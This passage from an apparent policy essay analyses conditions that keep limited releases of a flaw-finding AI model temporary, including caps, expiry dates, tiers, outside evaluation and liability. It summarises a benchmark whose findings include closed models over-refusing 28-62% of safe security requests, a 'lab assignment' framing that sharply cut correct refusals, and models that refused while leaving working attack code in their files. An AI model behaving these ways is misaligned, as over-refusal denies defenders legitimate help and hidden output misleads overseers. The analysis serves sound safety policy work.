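Review could also encourage developers to do more safety work before launch. If a jailbreak report can take a product offline for weeks, a developer has a stronger commercial reason to find the jailbreak first. This is probably the most useful effect government pressure could have, because the company that built the model would lose money when other people misuse it.

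The evidence so far is ambiguous. OpenAI had done most of its automated jailbreak testing before Sol's preview, so the government's request can't have prompted all of it. Anthropic and the Commerce Department worked together for weeks before the controls on Fable 5 ended, but outsiders can't tell how much new evidence changed officials' minds and how much negotiation did. Altman also spoke to Lutnick two days before Sol's launch. Companies will invest in contact with officials if a phone call helps them as much as a month of testing.

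A secret standard makes this worse because a developer can't aim its work at a test it doesn't know. The government has good reasons to keep some of the test secret, since developers could train models to do well on known questions, and detailed cyber benchmarks might help attackers. But it could still announce which abilities it measures, what kinds of evidence it accepts and how long it takes to answer, just as schools publish a syllabus while keeping exam questions secret.

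Developers also have a new reason to invest in checking who their users are. Anthropic had to shut out its American customers in June because it couldn't separate them from foreign ones. With better identity checks, it might have kept both models running for part of its market. But a government may be more willing to order a restriction when it knows the company can comply without disconnecting everyone.

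## Conditions that keep a limited release temporary

In the running example, general release is worth V = 100 to the developer, meeting the release standard costs c = 70, and staying in limited release is worth T = 40. Meeting the standard would net the developer 30, which is less than 40, so it stays in limited release. Six conditions could change that choice: published exit conditions, an expiry date, a cap on users or revenue, a separate standard for each tier, outside verification, and liability during the limited period. A developer can get around any one of them fairly easily, so they work best in combination.

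### Published exit conditions

A published exit condition addresses the fourth premise of the weakening argument, that nothing forces a limited release to end. Even without a legal penalty, it can put pressure on the developer as a public goal does, an effect Karnofsky described.

A developer can most easily evade an exit condition by making it too vague to fail, as with OpenAI's "right calibration" for Astra. It can also rewrite the condition later, though it can't easily hide the change if it has to keep old versions online. The main drawback of a fixed condition is rigidity, since a model might pass the published test but have a danger that the test misses. Whoever decides on wider release should therefore be able to refuse it for an unlisted reason, as long as they publish that reason.

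Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, suggest a way to record such decisions. Their Access Assessment Matrix sets styles of access, such as chat or fine-tuning, against groups of users, such as researchers or the public. The developer tests what the model can do under each style and judges the skill, time and resources of each group. For the model that finds software flaws, an illustrative matrix might look like this:

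| Style of access | Maintainers | Vetted testing firms | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested repairs | Yes, because they can ship them | Yes, for their clients' systems | Not until outsiders have tested the filters |
| Working attack code | No, because they can confirm a flaw without it | Yes, with the client's permission | No, because the developer can't tell who is asking |
| Fine-tuning | No, because it could remove refusals | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |

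A "no" in this table could last indefinitely, so Kembery and Reed also want developers to commit in advance to when they will grant or revoke each kind of access, and to report what would change each decision. If the evidence is unclear, they suggest a period of closely monitored access through an API.

Kembery and Reed offer no evidence that companies with such a matrix make better decisions. A company could choose its customers first and fill in the reasons afterwards. Kembery and Reed also warn that publishing a policy without carrying it out properly could reduce support for legislation without making access safer.

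### Caps and expiry dates

A cap on users or revenue addresses the second premise, that a limited release pays part of the reward early. If a cap cuts T from 40 to 25, the developer finishes, since 30 exceeds 25. If the 40 comes from fifty firms that each pay the same, any cap of 37 firms or fewer would bring T below 30.

A developer could evade a cap on users by admitting a few very large firms, or a reseller with thousands of clients. It could evade a cap on revenue by selling the model cheaply as part of a larger contract. A cap also means that some defenders have to wait and the developer gets fewer reports of faults.

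An expiry date addresses the fourth premise directly. If income arrives at a steady rate and the limited release must end halfway through its planned period, T falls to 20 and the developer again finishes.

Financial regulators already use both tools in regulatory sandboxes, supervised programmes in which firms test new products under relaxed rules. The UK's financial regulator proposed a six-month test, after which a firm would seek approval to sell more widely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* describes AI sandboxes with time limits that often admit four to twenty organisations at once. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025), a brief from an American advocacy group, calls for limits on the scope and duration of waivers to make the waivers less likely to become a privilege for the chosen firms.

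A developer can evade an expiry date by replacing the model with a slightly different one, which gets a new date. The date should therefore apply to an ability, such as writing exploits, and carry over to any successor. Developers should also face a penalty for missing the date, since many drug companies missed the planned dates for their confirmatory trials.

An expiry date can backfire if the standard is too expensive to meet. Suppose c is 120. The developer would lose 20 by finishing, so it collects 20 from the limited release and then withdraws the model, which also ends the defenders' access. Or it presses for a weaker standard. If it gets one and can release the model at a total cost of 65, as in the earlier example, it gains 35.

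| Condition | T | c = 70, fixed standard | c = 120, fixed standard | Either cost, if the developer can weaken the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | Stays limited | Stays limited | Stays limited |
| Cap | 25 | Finishes | Stays limited | Weakens the standard |
| Expiry halfway | 20 | Finishes | Withdraws the model at expiry | Weakens the standard |

A cap or expiry date makes staying limited less attractive, but the last column shows that even when c is 70, the developer gains more by weakening the standard (35) than by meeting it (30). Caps and dates are therefore safe to rely on only if someone other than the developer controls the standard.

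### A limit that moves with the evidence

A regulator could also start with a small cap and raise or lower it as evidence arrives. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) calls this an adaptive sandbox.

In the model, a firm and a regulator don't know whether a technology is beneficial or harmful. Both learn as the firm expands it, but the firm learns more and is more willing to take risks. The regulator limits expansion to the point where it would stop if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. The firm pays no extra tax for expanding up to that limit and may not expand beyond it.

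Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives the regulator a better worst-case result, whatever the firm learns and however much it likes risk. They worry most about the firm becoming slightly too confident because nothing has gone wrong yet.

Suppose a developer is 80% sure its model is safe, and a dangerous model would have a 50% chance of causing a visible incident each month. After two months without an incident, the developer is 94% sure. If it will expand at 90% but the regulator would require 99%, the developer expands too soon. A hard limit prevents this because it doesn't depend on the developer's confidence.

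A simple tax on expansion may not be enough to limit the worst-case loss. In one of Koh and Sanguanmoo's examples, the regulator's caution is 2 on a standard economic scale. With the tax, the worst-case loss stays limited if the firm's caution is 1.6 but can grow without limit if it is 1.4.

Subsidies below the limit are also a mistake in this model, because they give a firm a reason to keep expanding after bad news. This matters for real sandboxes, where regulators may start to promote the firms they have chosen. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) finds little evidence on whether sandboxes are good policy. The existing evidence suggests that they help participating firms but doesn't show whether anyone else benefits.

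Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add that a regulator can learn by waiting. Some side effects become visible only with time, so the regulator caps how fast the technology can expand in each period. Waiting can also give people time to develop safeguards.

The regulator might let a developer expand a limited release from 30 firms to 100 after good results, or make the developer cut it to 10 after bad ones. This is gentler than a fixed expiry date when c is 120, because defenders can keep some access while the work continues.

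But neither paper shows that the developer would do the work. When a firm in these models stops below the limit, the regulator would also want to stop if it knew what the firm knows. A developer that stops because fifty firms pay well, though, may have learned nothing bad about its model. Both papers assume that expansion is irreversible, which fits published weights much better than hosted access. They also leave open where the limits should be, which is the hardest part for a regulator.

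### A separate standard for each tier

Setting a separate standard for each tier addresses the third premise, that a limited release doesn't require the model to meet the full standard. This helps most if the work for the first tier also counts towards general release, as the earlier comparison of filters and customer checks showed.

A developer could evade this by meeting the first standard entirely through customer checks. It could also call ordinary customers "testers" to put them in a less demanding tier. However, a stricter first standard would delay maintainers' access to the model.

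Toh and Jain's Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model has three tiers:

- Tier 1 is for learning. Anyone can use these deliberately limited models, even anonymously, and developers can publish the weights.
- Tier 2 is for research and development, with identity checks and monitoring that increase with the model's abilities.
- Tier 3 is for frontier models. Only vetted organisations get access, the provider records their use, and nobody can download the weights publicly.

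An independent body would score each system on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The system would be placed in the highest tier it receives on any of the four. For example, a flaw-finding model offered as a teaching aid would still be in Tier 3 because of its capability. If safety evidence is missing, the system would get the narrowest access within its tier or move up a tier until the developer supplies the evidence. This is a good default because it makes the developer responsible for filling gaps in the evidence.

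However, because the rule always applies the highest score, better safeguards can't move a frontier model out of Tier 3. The developer would have little reason to spend the 70, since it still wouldn't get general release. A better rule would assess each version separately, so that a public version without the dangerous ability could qualify for a lower tier.

Toh and Jain describe their access curves as illustrative, not measured. They also acknowledge that the system depends on institutions to run it and on evaluation science, which is still young.

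### Outside verification

Outside verification also addresses the third premise, because it makes it harder for a developer to pass without meeting the required standard. If the evaluator makes the final decision, the developer can no longer gain 35 by weakening the standard.

A developer could try to evade a required outside evaluation by choosing a friendly evaluator, tuning the model to a known test, or submitting a safer version than the one it sells. The evaluation also adds fees and delay, and it gives another group of people access to a dangerous model.

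*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) offers a test that an evaluator could use at a release gate. It has 430 tasks built from known software flaws and hacking competitions. For each one, a model has to explain the flaw, produce a small demonstration that it is real, and write a working attack.

Explaining a flaw always counts as safe, and writing an attack always counts as risky. The demonstrations are harder to classify, so three security experts scored each from 1 (shows only that the flaw can be triggered) to 4 (already works as an attack). Evaluators can choose the highest score that counts as safe, which is 2 in the main results.

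To check the scores, the researchers gave two models a demonstration and asked them to turn it into an attack. With demonstrations that scored 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without them. With demonstrations that scored 3, it succeeded on 17 of 24 tasks, compared with 14 without them.

Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. Saebo and colleagues score each model by adding the share of safe requests it accepts to the share of risky ones it refuses, then subtracting 1. A perfect model would score 1. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.724, while a crude rule that accepts every request to explain a flaw and refuses everything else would score 0.733. A gate with a pass mark of 0.7 would therefore accept a model that followed the crude rule and couldn't distinguish a harmless demonstration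 from a dangerous one.

The three open-weight models rarely refused. They completed 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check, so blocking these requests in a closed model may not stop many attackers.

CyberDualEval is promising as one part of a gate, but it leaves several things unproved:

- The researchers ran each request once per model. Pairs of experts gave the same score only about half the time, although they agreed on which side of the line a demonstration fell 82% of the time.
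- Most requests were plain ones, not jailbreaks. In a smaller test, telling GPT-5.6 Terra that the work was for a lab assignment cut its correct refusals from 54.5% to 20.8%.
- In 12 cases, a model refused but had already left a working demonstration or attack among its files. An evaluator should therefore check the files as well as the answer.
- Filters outside the models, or switches to a weaker model, accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. A tier with looser filters would need its own test.

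### Liability during the limited period

Liability addresses the second premise by reducing what the developer keeps from a limited release. If the developer expects to pay 12 for harm, T falls to 28 and finishing is better. But the public can cause harm too. If the developer also expects to pay 5 after general release, even with good safeguards, finishing gains only 25, which is less than 28, so the release stays limited. A law could reduce liability for developers that pass an outside gate, though this would give them less reason to maintain their safeguards afterwards.

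A developer could evade liability by making customers cover claims, or by selling through a subsidiary with little money. Liability may also discourage the developer from admitting volunteers who can't afford insurance. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that regulators can charge for harm only after a technology has spread far enough to reveal it, and regulation was supposed to prevent that spread. Gans's model covers only the bank's liability, so how much an AI developer should pay remains open.

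### A complete gate for the flaw-finding model

The gate below combines all six conditions. It controls the general release of a version that finds flaws and suggests repairs but refuses to write attacks. All values are illustrative.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| First users | 30 maintainers of widely used programs, including at least 10 volunteers who get paid help with repairs |
| Standard for first access | The filters planned for the public version are already running, and outsiders have checked the developer's security |
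| Dates | Access opens on 1 March 2027, the developer reports progress on 10 May, and the decision is due by 19 July |
| Decider | Three experts appointed by a national AI safety institute, for a fee that doesn't depend on the result |
| Repairs | Maintainers have shipped repairs for at least 80% of the severe flaws found by 10 May |
| Usefulness | The public version helps with at least 80% of safe requests in a new test modelled on CyberDualEval |
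| Misuse | Outside testers get no working attacks in 300 varied attempts, including jailbreaks |
| Liability | The developer pays for harm caused through any account it has admitted |
| Early withdrawal | The developer suspends access if someone uses the model in a real attack |

If fifty firms would be worth 40, thirty are worth 24, which is less than the 30 the developer gains by finishing. The 20 weeks are slightly longer than the 19 it would take to ship and install an average patch, based on Landolt and colleagues' figures. The 80% threshold for usefulness is above the 73% that the crude rule would achieve in CyberDualEval, so the model has to tell some safe demonstrations from risky ones to meet it.

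If the attempts are independent, zero successes in 300 gives about 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 1%, so the model passes. Seven or more successes would happen only about 3% of the time if the true rate were 1%, so the model fails. One to six successes are inconclusive. Even a model with a true rate of 0.1% has only about a 74% chance of passing the first time.

A model that meets all the thresholds goes on general release within two weeks. As in the approval rule that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, the developer can't continue the trial on the same terms. No law in the United States gives an institute this power over the release, so the developer would have to write the dates and the panel's authority into its contracts with the first users.

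If someone publishes the weights of a comparable model before 19 July, the experts have two weeks to decide whether waiting still protects anyone. If the developer replaces its own model, the successor keeps the same dates.

If the misuse result is inconclusive, or maintainers have shipped between 50% and 80% of the repairs, the developer gets one extension, until 13 September. The developer can't admit more customers during that time. Any second misuse test uses 500 new attempts, because repeating the 300-attempt test would nearly double the chance that an unsafe model passes by luck.

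A result that is still inconclusive on 13 September counts as a failure. The public doesn't get the model, but the 30 maintainers can keep using it at a price that covers only the developer's costs. The maintainers can continue making repairs, and the developer no longer profits from leaving the work unfinished.
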